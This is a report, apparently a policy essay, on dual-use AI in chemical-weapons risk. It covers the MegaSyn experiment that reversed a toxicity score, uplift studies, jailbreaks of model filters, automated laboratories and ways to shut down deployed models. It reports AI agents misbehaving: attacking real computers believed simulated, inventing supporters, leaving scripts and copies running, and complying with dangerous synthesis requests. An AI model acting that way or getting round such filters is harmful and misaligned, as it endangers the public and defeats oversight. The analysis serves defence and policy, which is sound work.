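Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosts a conference every two years on research that might threaten the bans on chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was invited to speak there about how drug-discovery AI could be misused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its researchers had worked on Ebola and on nerve poisons, but they had never considered that their own software could be misused.

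Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried it. They wrote up the result with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

### How a score steers the designs

The company's software, MegaSyn, combines a *generator* model, which proposes molecules, with *predictor* models, which estimate what each molecule would do in the body. The predictors learn from molecules whose effects chemists already know. The generator learns from large collections of drug-like molecules, so that its proposals are chemically plausible. Ekins told Radiolab (2022) that the company had tried to train it "to make things that a chemist would make". The software combines the predictions for each molecule into a score, adjusts the generator to produce more molecules like the high scorers, and repeats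 the process.

The same method could design soup. A generator trained on cookbooks proposes recipes, one predictor estimates how good each would taste on a scale from 0 to 10, and another estimates how salty it would be. A cook who wants tasty soup without much salt could use the rule

*score* = *taste* − *salt*

Suppose a tomato soup gets 8 for taste and 2 for salt, while a fish broth gets 6 and 7. If the score is taste minus salt, the tomato soup gets 6 and the broth gets −1, so the next batch of recipes will look more like the tomato soup. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus but leaves the cookbooks and both predictors the same, the tomato soup scores 10 and the broth scores 13, and the recipes get saltier with every round.

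MegaSyn normally rewarded a molecule for acting on a disease target and penalised it for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded toxicity as well. Ekins compared the change to turning a one into a zero, according to The Japan Times (2022). The researchers also steered the generator towards molecules resembling VX, without giving it the exact structure.

The experiment was close to the company's ordinary work. Urbina said running it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same enzyme as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. Technology with both peaceful and harmful uses is called *dual use*.

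Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) report in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the run produced 40,000 molecules in under six hours. The computer was a 2015 Mac. The researchers compared the results with public databases and recognised VX and many other known chemical weapons. Many of the remaining molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

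### What the experiment proved

The best evidence that the method worked is that the software generated VX and other agents that chemists already knew to be deadly, even though none of them were in its training data. But the researchers had directed it towards VX, so this is much weaker evidence that it could find an entirely new kind of poison.

Nobody knows how toxic the new molecules are, because the researchers made none of them. Predictions of toxicity can be accurate, however. A report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban on these weapons, cites a system that was 87 percent accurate on average across nine kinds of toxicity test. Repeated animal tests agreed with each other only 81 percent of the time (OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

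Even a predictor that good can flag mostly harmless molecules when toxic ones are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 molecules are extremely toxic, and the predictor classifies 87 percent of both the toxic and the harmless ones correctly. It flags 87 toxic molecules and 12,987 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged molecules are dangerous. The share on the company's list may be much higher, since the software was searching near a known poison. However, predictors are least reliable for molecules unlike those they were trained on, and picking the molecules with the highest scores also picks out the predictor's worst overestimates.

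The researchers could have narrowed the list with further computing, but the result made them uneasy and they stopped. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, agreed with that decision, arguing that once they had shown the threat was possible, they had a duty not to take it further.

### Critics and the authors' reply

Much of the criticism concerned *uplift*, which is how much a tool adds to a person's ability to do harm. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubted that an attacker would need a new compound, since the known ones are deadly enough.

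Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agrees that the experiment was easy. He writes that almost anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a program for reducing toxicity can also increase it. But he puts the likelihood of an AI-designed agent ever becoming a practical threat at "very, very low", partly because no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible to make. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* argues that the many practical obstacles to turning a drug design into a medicine also apply to turning a toxic design into a usable poison.

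Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies weapons programmes, noted that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory repeatedly failed in practice.

These objections are mostly sound, but they apply more to the headlines than to the paper. The authors claimed only that someone could design "virtual potential toxic molecules" with little effort, time or computing power. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they meant the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. In July 2022 they followed the paper with a letter to the same journal, *A teachable moment for dual-use*. Ekins told Scientific American that these tools have a lot of value and he did not want to portray them as bad, but that they also have a dark side.

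The experiment fully supports the narrow claim that a company with a harmless purpose had unknowingly built most of what it needed to design poisons, and that other companies with similar software are probably in the same position. But it did not measure uplift, which would have required comparing what people could achieve with and without the software, and the people in this case were already experts.

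The case also doesn't meet the definition of an uncontrolled experiment, since it affected nobody outside the company. But only the judgement of the people running it kept it under control, and no outsider would have known if they had continued.

### Controlling who can use the tools

The researchers' main proposal was to control access. Someone who has a copy of a design program can change its scoring rule, as the researchers did. Someone who uses the program through an *application programming interface* (API) sends requests to the maker's computers and gets back only the results, so the maker sets the scoring rule. The maker can also limit how many molecules each user generates and cut off anyone whose requests look suspicious.

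The paper also suggested waiting lists, so that toolmakers could check people's credentials before giving them access to models, data or code. OpenAI had restricted access to its early language model GPT-3 this way. Connor Coley, a professor at MIT, suggested a compromise in which anyone may use certain models but not alter their code.

The researchers also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone who designs toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They wanted more ethics training for students and an industry code of conduct, as Hendrix reports on the website Tech Policy Press. In 2023 they published ten recommendations, including keeping a person involved in the design process and stating in scientific papers how the work could be misused.

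Critics disagreed about whether this was too much or too little. Von Csefalvay objected that the authors had not shown the problem existed. He expected regulation to hinder honest researchers without stopping a determined government or a well-funded group, which could build its own tools. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought regulation might be premature. By contrast, *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that good intentions and better training are not enough, and that governing such risks requires attention to the social setting in which scientists work.

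Restricting a tool to an API does little to stop people from producing designs they can already make with free software. MegaSyn was built on open-source code and resembled other generators that anyone could download. Nobody can recall those copies or the downloaded weights of an open-weight model. Access controls are therefore most useful for new tools that are clearly better than the free ones, and only if the maker applies them before release. However, outside researchers can't inspect or improve a program that they can reach only through an API.

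The authors promised that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would restrict access to any MegaSyn models it offered to outsiders, or provide them only through an API. It is unclear whether the company did so.

### Better tools and uneven safeguards

AI's record in drug discovery is less reassuring now than it was in 2022, when AI had not been very good at inventing drugs and so seemed unlikely to be good at inventing weapons. The OPCW's advisers report that several AI-designed drugs have reached Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in patients. Some projects have also completed the early stages of development in two to three years, whereas the whole process from discovery to approval traditionally takes 10 to 15. The companies still had to make the drugs and test them on people, because predictions alone could not establish that the drugs were safe or effective.

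Design tools have also become easier to obtain and more autonomous. Some companies rent them out over the internet, others sell them to industry, and free versions run on a user's own computer. The advisers describe AI agents that can coordinate the design, evaluation and improvement of molecules with little supervision. In 2022 Urbina and Ekins had to know which part of their own software to change, whereas a user who only has to state a goal may need less expertise. A general-purpose chatbot or agent may refuse a harmful request, but a specialised design program may have no such check.

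The advisers discuss three safeguards that toolmakers could adopt: checking who users are and what they want the tool for, blocking attempts to design prohibited or especially dangerous chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. These are mostly proposals, and some companies offer design and planning tools with little or no checking of users. The advisers want the OPCW to keep a list of suppliers, partly to find out which already have safeguards, so the organisation apparently did not have complete information about this in March 2026.

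A filter for dangerous chemicals can recognise a known nerve agent by comparing a request with a list, but for a new molecule it has to rely on a toxicity predictor, which makes mistakes. A strict filter will therefore block some legitimate work on drugs for Alzheimer's disease, while a lenient one will miss some poisons. Vetting users instead avoids this problem but doesn't stop a trusted employee from misusing the tool.

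### What the OPCW's advisers concluded

The OPCW set up a group of 15 experts to study AI throughout 2025. They concluded that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the chemical weapons ban, and that tools for legitimate research could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. They also saw large benefits for the OPCW, such as identifying unknown substances and finding inconsistencies in governments' declarations.

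The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, including newly invented ones. But inspections and trade controls rely heavily on lists of named chemicals and chemical families. Authorities also look for suspicious purchases of ingredients and equipment, but someone who only designs molecules on a computer buys neither. If a malicious group repeated the 2022 experiment on its own machine, authorities might never detect it.

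The advisers therefore recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of requests to design tools or sensitive requests made over anonymous connections. The list would help only with tools that run on a supplier's computers, because nobody else sees what a user does with a downloaded program. The OPCW also has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It can warn suppliers, work with scientific journals and advise governments, but it cannot make a company check its customers.

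The advisers also recommend that the OPCW use AI defensively, to explore chemicals similar to known weapons, look for gaps in existing controls, and predict how detectors would respond to substances that nobody has yet made. Inspectors could then recognise a new agent the first time someone used it. Von Csefalvay argued in 2022 that the models of the time could not help anyone find a substance that escaped controls or detection. The advisers evidently think such a search is now worth trying, which weakens his objection.

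This work would produce a list very similar to the one Collaborations Pharmaceuticals kept secret, and it would be more dangerous if it leaked because experts would have checked it. The OPCW would need to keep the list on isolated machines and give very few people access.

Governments also want to share AI tools for chemical safety more widely. At a workshop in Hangzhou in September 2026, Chinese vice-minister Xie Yuansheng offered to help develop shared AI resources for the ban on chemical weapons and to help developing countries gain digital skills (People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods*, 2026). Tools for training inspectors or identifying samples carry little risk. The risk of a toxicity predictor is harder to classify, because it can help a regulator find dangerous chemicals but can also steer a generative model towards them.

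### Why the authors withheld the list

A chemist can write such a molecule as a short line of text. At 50 characters each, 40,000 designs would take up about two megabytes, less than many phone photos. Once such a file was public, nobody could withdraw it. Governments could add the worst substances to the treaty's lists, but that would not make them less toxic. Publishing the designs would help defenders prepare detectors and treatments, but an expert body could receive the designs privately for that purpose.

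A leaked list could also become more dangerous over time. In 2022 nobody could tell which of the 40,000 molecules were truly deadly, but a better predictor might one day identify them. This risk is limited, since anyone with a better predictor and a generator could produce a new list within hours. Keeping this list secret therefore probably matters less than its size suggests. Still, withholding it had almost no downside, because readers could understand the warning without it.

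The researchers also withheld the details of their method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins's slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, describe a cautious publication process. Before submitting the paper, the researchers removed sensitive details and got approval from Spiez Laboratory. The editor and reviewers then removed more details, and publication took five months.

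"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" made the idea of reversing the score public, and this can't be undone. Ekins heard from the White House, the US defence department and the FBI, and also from companies with business proposals. In his slides he asks whether the paper should have been published at all, and advises researchers to weigh the risks before starting such work.

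Publishing the warning was probably the right choice. Many drug developers and officials had never considered the problem, and if von Csefalvay is correct that specialists already knew the trick, capable attackers learned little from the paper. Some less expert people may have got the idea from it, but they would still have had to choose a molecule from thousands of uncertain predictions and then make it.

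## From a designed molecule to a weapon: chemistry assistants and automated laboratories

The 40,000 molecules from the 2022 experiment existed only on a computer. To use one as a weapon, somebody would have had to make it, keep it from decaying and get it to the victims. AI can now help with some practical laboratory work. Chatbots help people troubleshoot experiments, and agents have begun to operate laboratory instruments.

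### Four stages after the design

An attacker first has to obtain materials and equipment without making a supplier suspicious. They then have to make the substance, usually in several steps, and a mistake in any step can spoil the product or poison them. Many toxic chemicals break down in storage or corrode their containers, so the attacker also has to stabilise the product. Finally, a harmful dose has to reach many people at once, but moving air quickly dilutes a vapour.

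Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of getting through each of the four stages. Its chance of getting through all of them is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance doubles to one in 5,000. If AI doubles it at every stage, the overall chance rises 16-fold, to one in 625. Real stages are not independent, because a group with money and good chemists has an advantage at all of them. But AI still raises the overall chance much more if it helps with the work itself as well as the planning.

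### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private group to have completed all four stages. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and several university-trained chemists. It bought supplies through companies it controlled and built a plant meant to produce the nerve agent sarin by the tonne.

The plant never worked as planned. Leaks poisoned some of the sect's members, and in July 1994 neighbours complained of a foul smell. The sect did make smaller amounts of sarin, and on 27 June 1994 it released some in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died 14 years later. On 20 March 1995, expecting a police raid, members released a hurriedly made, impure batch on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died, the last of them in 2020, and more than 5,000 went to hospital. The impurity and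 the crude method of release probably saved many lives.

Police were slow to detect the sect's role. After the Matsumoto attack, they first suspected a resident whose wife was among the victims. They did not raid the sect until two days after the subway attack, nearly nine months after the Matsumoto attack.

Aum's experience is better evidence that chemical weapons are hard to make in quantity than that they are hard to make at all, although people often cite it as proof of the latter. The sect's chemists did produce a nerve agent, whereas its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. The plant had repeated practical faults, and an adviser who could diagnose them might have helped.

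### What the chemistry tests measured

AI developers usually put chemical and biological weapons in one risk category, but most of their evidence is about biological weapons. One reason is that an infection can spread from person to person, while a chemical harms only the people exposed to it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives some results for biology and chemistry separately. AISI used more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on topics such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. Human experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. The best models beat the biologists' score by 60 percent, scoring about 61 percent. AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up". The gap between the subjects may partly reflect the chemists' higher score, since a model would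 need about 77 percent to beat them by the same proportion.

AISI tested nothing newer than October 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model led on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including in organic chemistry.

AISI also tested troubleshooting, which is closer to the help Aum needed. Experts scored 44 percent on the biology questions and 38 percent on the chemistry questions. The best models scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts' biology score, but this comparison doesn't cover chemistry. In mid-2025 models also began to beat experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, in tests that AISI based on its biology tasks.

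A model that answers questions well does not necessarily provide uplift. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 20 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the group with AI would have.

The advantage was much smaller when people had to do the laboratory work themselves. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a biology laboratory, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with models and 7 percent of those without them completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the models gave no statistically significant advantage on that measure, although they seemed to help modestly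 with individual tasks. Only about nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial can rule out a large effect but not a small one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge.

Both of those laboratory studies were in biology. A similar trial in chemistry could use harmless substances that are about as hard to make as dangerous ones. Until researchers publish such a trial, claims about how much a chatbot helps a novice chemist will rest mainly on question sets and expert opinion.

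### How developers rate their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new one. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it acknowledges that this is hard to establish, and judges that the model has not reached CB-2.

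Three chemistry experts used a version of the model without its safeguards to develop attack scenarios, then scored its help from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3. The third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Three ratings are too few to show whether the experts disagreed because they asked for different things, prompted the model differently or applied different standards. Biology experts gave a median score of 2. The card's automated tests of weapons-related capabilities covered only biology.

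The experts rated most of the resulting scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the model themselves. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent, reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible. The model made errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as established figures, and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some people knew enough to catch these errors, but others carried them forward. In a chemistry laboratory, a tenfold error can ruin a batch or injure the person making it.

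An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticises the reliance on so few experts and finds no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological conclusions, as it had for other risks. This criticism seems right, particularly for chemistry, where one more expert could have changed the overall finding.

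In June 2026, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) introduced an updated threshold for new weapons, which makes ratings from before and after the change harder to compare.

Anthropic ran two 16-hour research exercises with Mythos 5.2, released in November, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In the rare-earth exercise, 14 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in time without the model, and 13 of 16 believed the same in the virus exercise. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the model has not reached CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not specified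 what score would count as reaching it. Neither exercise measured how well anyone could make a toxic chemical.

OpenAI also combines the two fields. In *ChatGPT agent*, it treats the product of that name, released in July 2025, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activates extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. Google groups chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level in this combined category. Caution without proof is sensible when the harm could be irreversible, but these ratings should not be read as measurements of chemical uplift.

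### Filters on chemical requests

Anthropic releases the same model in two forms. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, whose filters block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic introduced the filters in June 2026, a weaker model answered the blocked requests, which occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). In August the company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that virology stayed blocked, as did toxicology, the area that matters most for chemical weapons.

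Filters can fail, and AISI found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer has forbidden, for every system it had tested. Of two models released six months apart, the first took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak for requests about biological weapons, and the second took more than seven hours. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, so chemical requests may have weaker protection even where a developer's policy sets the same threshold for both fields. Users can remove the filters on open-weight models altogether.

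Monitoring can catch some people whom the filters miss. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports another case from biology. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

### Laboratories run by AI

In December 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Given a goal in plain English, it searched the web, read the manuals of laboratory equipment and wrote code to run a robot that measures and mixes liquids. It carried out two well-known types of reaction, and when its code for a heating device failed, it used the manual to correct the code. People still moved the sample plates between machines.

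The team also tested whether the system would plan the production of dangerous or illegal substances. According to an early version of the paper, the system complied with 4 of 11 such requests. Nobody made the substances, so the test did not show whether the plans would have worked. Current models have stronger filters, but the result showed that connecting a model to laboratory equipment does not ensure that it will refuse dangerous requests.

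A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, showed why someone has to check an automated laboratory's results. In 2023 its developers reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis had misidentified the products. Such mistakes also limit misuse, because an attacker who cannot identify the product does not have a usable weapon.

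By 2026 agents could coordinate several instruments for hours. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent tested how an effect changes with dose, working about three times faster than before. It used a robot arm, cameras and other devices connected to three incompatible computers. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restored a laser's precise setting without human help 99.3 percent of the time. A 100-step chemical process with the same success rate at each step would finish without help only about half the time.

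People still have to recognise physical problems that a model misreads. When protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to steer Claude away from treating the resulting errors as software bugs. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers deliberately caused six faults, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the software company noze. Such tests can show how a system copes with accidents, but not whether it would refuse a dangerous instruction.

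### The Model Hardware Standard

These recent projects were pilots of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for agents to operate physical devices. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia research campus in Virginia and opened it to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, specialists usually need weeks or months to connect laboratory machines to one another, and the standard reduces this to hours or minutes.

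Each device gets a *driver*, a program that lets the computer operate it through simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. The user describes the device in ordinary language, including facts that no program could work out, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this description to produce a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent can then direct the work step by step, or write a script that runs without the agent.

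A common standard could make laboratories safer. Many developers already connect Claude to equipment with their own code, and a shared format at least gives them an obvious place to set limits. But a limit protects people only if the user includes it and sets it correctly. Also, while a script runs on its own, the model cannot change course and produces no new reasoning for a monitor to check.

The standard works with any AI model, including open-source ones, according to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (2026). Anthropic's filters protect only its own models, so a laboratory that uses another company's model gets whatever safeguards that company provides. Anthropic intends to make the standard open source and could not withdraw it after that. Before the release, it plans to develop safety tests with its partners and strengthen its rules against misuse.

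In the July 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers after wrongly concluding that they were simulated. An agent that made the same mistake about a heater or a robot arm could injure someone in seconds. Laboratories should therefore state which machines are real and which actions are forbidden, because direct instructions worked better than evidence in those tests. They should also keep the most important limits where the agent cannot change them.

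None of the six published pilots involved making a new chemical. They measured proteins, copied DNA, tested doses or adjusted microscopes and lasers. The pilots show that agents can run laboratory equipment, but not that they can produce a difficult or dangerous substance.

### Controls that do not depend on the model

Several older controls work whether an attacker uses an AI model, a textbook or a trained chemist.

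| Control | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspections | Weapons production at declared industrial sites | Small private laboratories |
| Supplier checks and export licences | Suspicious orders for listed chemicals and equipment | Theft, and buyers who appear legitimate |
| Screening by contract laboratories | Requests to make listed chemicals | New molecules that nobody recognises as toxic |
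| Physical interlocks | Overheating, excess pressure and collisions | Harmful work within normal operating limits |

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack, and has 193 member states. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers those it uses in bulk, such as a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it to their governments, and the OPCW inspects roughly 240 of several thousand industrial sites each year.

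This system is good at preventing a government from secretly using a large chemical industry to make weapons. Finding a small group that is making them is mainly a job for the police, and the treaty requires members to make this a crime. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 28 years.

The schedules also change slowly. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members agreed to add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Listing whole families can cover molecules nobody has made yet, but design software can also propose molecules outside those families.

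Supplier checks happen before anyone has made anything, so they are the best chance of preventing harm altogether. More than 40 countries coordinate their export licences through an informal body called the Australia Group, and responsible sellers ask who a buyer is and what the order is for. Aum got past suppliers because its companies looked like ordinary customers. Agents could make this problem worse by inventing customers, much as one invented supporters for its code in AISI's July test. A supplier should confirm a customer's legal identity and premises, which are harder to fake than an email account.

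Contract laboratories make molecules to order, so their customers don't need the skill to make them. This makes the laboratory's own check especially important. Companies that make DNA to order have widely shared screening methods, although AI can sometimes design around them. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten dangerous viruses, and the company doubts that success on the test means much in practice. Chemistry has no shared standard as well developed as the one for DNA. An experienced chemist may recognise a suspicious new molecule that a list would miss, so a contract laboratory that automates its work should keep a person in charge of accepting orders.

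An *interlock* is a device that physically prevents a dangerous state, such as a switch that cuts a heater's power above a set temperature. If the switch does not rely on the computer, it works even when an agent has taken control of that computer, as OpenAI's agents did with the package server. But an interlock responds only to what it measures, so a temperature switch cannot distinguish a medicine from a poison made at the same temperature.

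### How long the physical barriers will last

People who think the risk is low can point to Aum's factory and to the novices in Active Site's laboratory. Aum had far more money and expertise than most criminals and still failed to produce sarin on the scale it wanted. The novices had frontier models for eight weeks and were no more likely to finish than novices without them. Laboratory robots also usually handle tiny volumes, enough to test a drug but far too little for an attack on a crowd. Making larger amounts brings new problems with heat, leaks and equipment, which Aum's plant never overcame.

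The opposing view is that AI is weakening several barriers at once. Models now give better troubleshooting advice than human experts, at least on biology questions. Reviewers found Mythos 5.1 very strong at planning and logistics, so it can also help outside the laboratory. Machines can replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. The models in Active Site's trial are now well over a year old. Aum's history shows that a badly executed attack can still kill people.

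For an untrained person working alone, the first view is more convincing. The limited evidence from real laboratory work shows no large benefit for novices, and a chatbot cannot supply materials or equipment. The concern is greater for a group that already has chemists, money and a workshop. Such a group can recognise a model's mistakes and may need only one piece of advice to succeed where it has repeatedly failed. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers is consistent with this, although it does not separate chemistry from biology.

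Automated laboratories probably add little to the chemical risk today, because the published projects are small, supervised and mostly biological. That would change if customers could rent machines remotely to make unfamiliar chemicals in larger amounts, with an AI agent handling any problems and nobody reviewing the orders. Identity checks and human review of orders would be much easier to build into these services from the start than to add once customers relied on ordering without them.

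## Ways to shut down a deployed model, and the AI Kill Switch Act

A temperature switch can stop a heater that an agent has set too high, but no such switch protects a company whose servers an agent is attacking over the internet. In that case, somebody has to stop the model itself. They might end a single run or disconnect a whole data centre, but the wider measures interrupt more people who have nothing to do with the problem.

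### From one run to a whole network

A developer loads copies of a model's weights onto many servers, and each copy serves many customers, so there are several ways to turn the model off. The times in this table are rough estimates and don't include detection time.

| Step | Who can take it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| End one run | Whoever operates the agent | Seconds to an hour |
| Revoke its credentials | The services that issued them | Minutes, once they know which ones |
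| Suspend a customer | The company that sells access | Minutes |
| Withdraw the model | The developer and any cloud companies that resell it | Hours |
| Lock its weights | The developer | Hours to days |
| Cut off computing power | The data centre's operator | Minutes, once they know which machines |
| Isolate a network | The network's owner | Minutes |

Ending a run interrupts only one task. The agent may have left ordinary programs running elsewhere, such as the remote-control script that Anthropic's research model installed on a company's system, and these can keep working without the model.

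Revoking credentials shuts an agent out even while it is still running. A victim can do this without knowing whose agent it is, as Hugging Face did. It also locks out any employee or program that uses the same credentials, and it fails if the agent has other credentials or can create new accounts.

Suspending a customer stops everything that customer has built on the model, including harmless services. A determined customer can sign up again under a false name or go to another company.

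Withdrawing a model cuts off every customer, but the developer may still be running copies for its own research. Locking the weights prevents anyone from starting new copies, but copies already in a server's memory keep running until someone finds them. OpenAI took ten days to find such copies in July.

Cutting the power stops a model on the affected machines whatever its software does. However, other customers in a shared data centre may lose their services, and the model keeps running if there is another copy elsewhere. Isolating a network leaves the machines on so that investigators can study them, but it can shut out the people making repairs, as it did at Facebook in 2021. It also comes too late if the agent already controls a machine outside the network.

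Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because a circuit breaker only has to compare a price with a limit. There is no single number for judging whether a model is out of control, so a person usually has to decide whether to shut it down, often before anyone understands what has happened.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already forced one large withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the order was a letter from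 the Commerce Department requiring an export licence.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within a day, while its other models kept working. The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that sessions in progress ended in errors and that new requests went to older models such as Opus 4.8.

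The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that the order did not affect. If that is right, withdrawing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so outsiders could not weigh the government's reasons.

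Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but that customers who used it through other companies' clouds waited longer.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within a day. The available legal tool was blunt, since an export rule also cut off Americans. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complains in an opinion article that officials had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world", and offers his bill as the remedy. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

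### When banks and hospitals depend on the model

Losing Fable, the newest model, for nineteen days was mostly an inconvenience, because older models could do much of the same work and few customers had relied on Fable for long. A future shutdown may be more disruptive, because Anthropic has announced an alliance with the technology company DXC to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines use.

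If a bank uses a model to check payments for fraud and that model is shut down, the bank must either let payments through unchecked or hold them until staff can look at them. A hospital that uses a model to pick out urgent test results would have to sort them by hand, and some patients would wait longer for treatment. To customers and patients, a deliberate shutdown would look much like the cloud outages of 2025 and 2026.

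The quickest fallback is an earlier version of the same model, because the customer's software can already use it. This fails if the earlier version has the same fault. Another developer's model avoids that problem, but the customer must have tested it beforehand and the developer must have spare capacity. If a company with 40 percent of the market shut down and all its customers moved to rivals, those rivals would need two-thirds more capacity at once. The last fallback is to work without AI, which requires enough staff who still know how to do the work themselves.

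Some rules already require such plans. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks must have a way to leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function. US health privacy rules require hospitals to plan how they will keep working if an emergency damages their electronic records. Neither rule was written for AI, and a plan for losing a cloud provider may not help if the cloud still works but one model on it is gone.

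Fallbacks also make it easier to decide on a shutdown. Suppose turning off a model would cost its customers $50 million a day, and officials see a 10 percent chance that it is causing $300 million of damage a day. The expected damage is $30 million a day, so they would probably wait for more evidence. If good fallbacks reduced the cost to $5 million a day, officials should act immediately.

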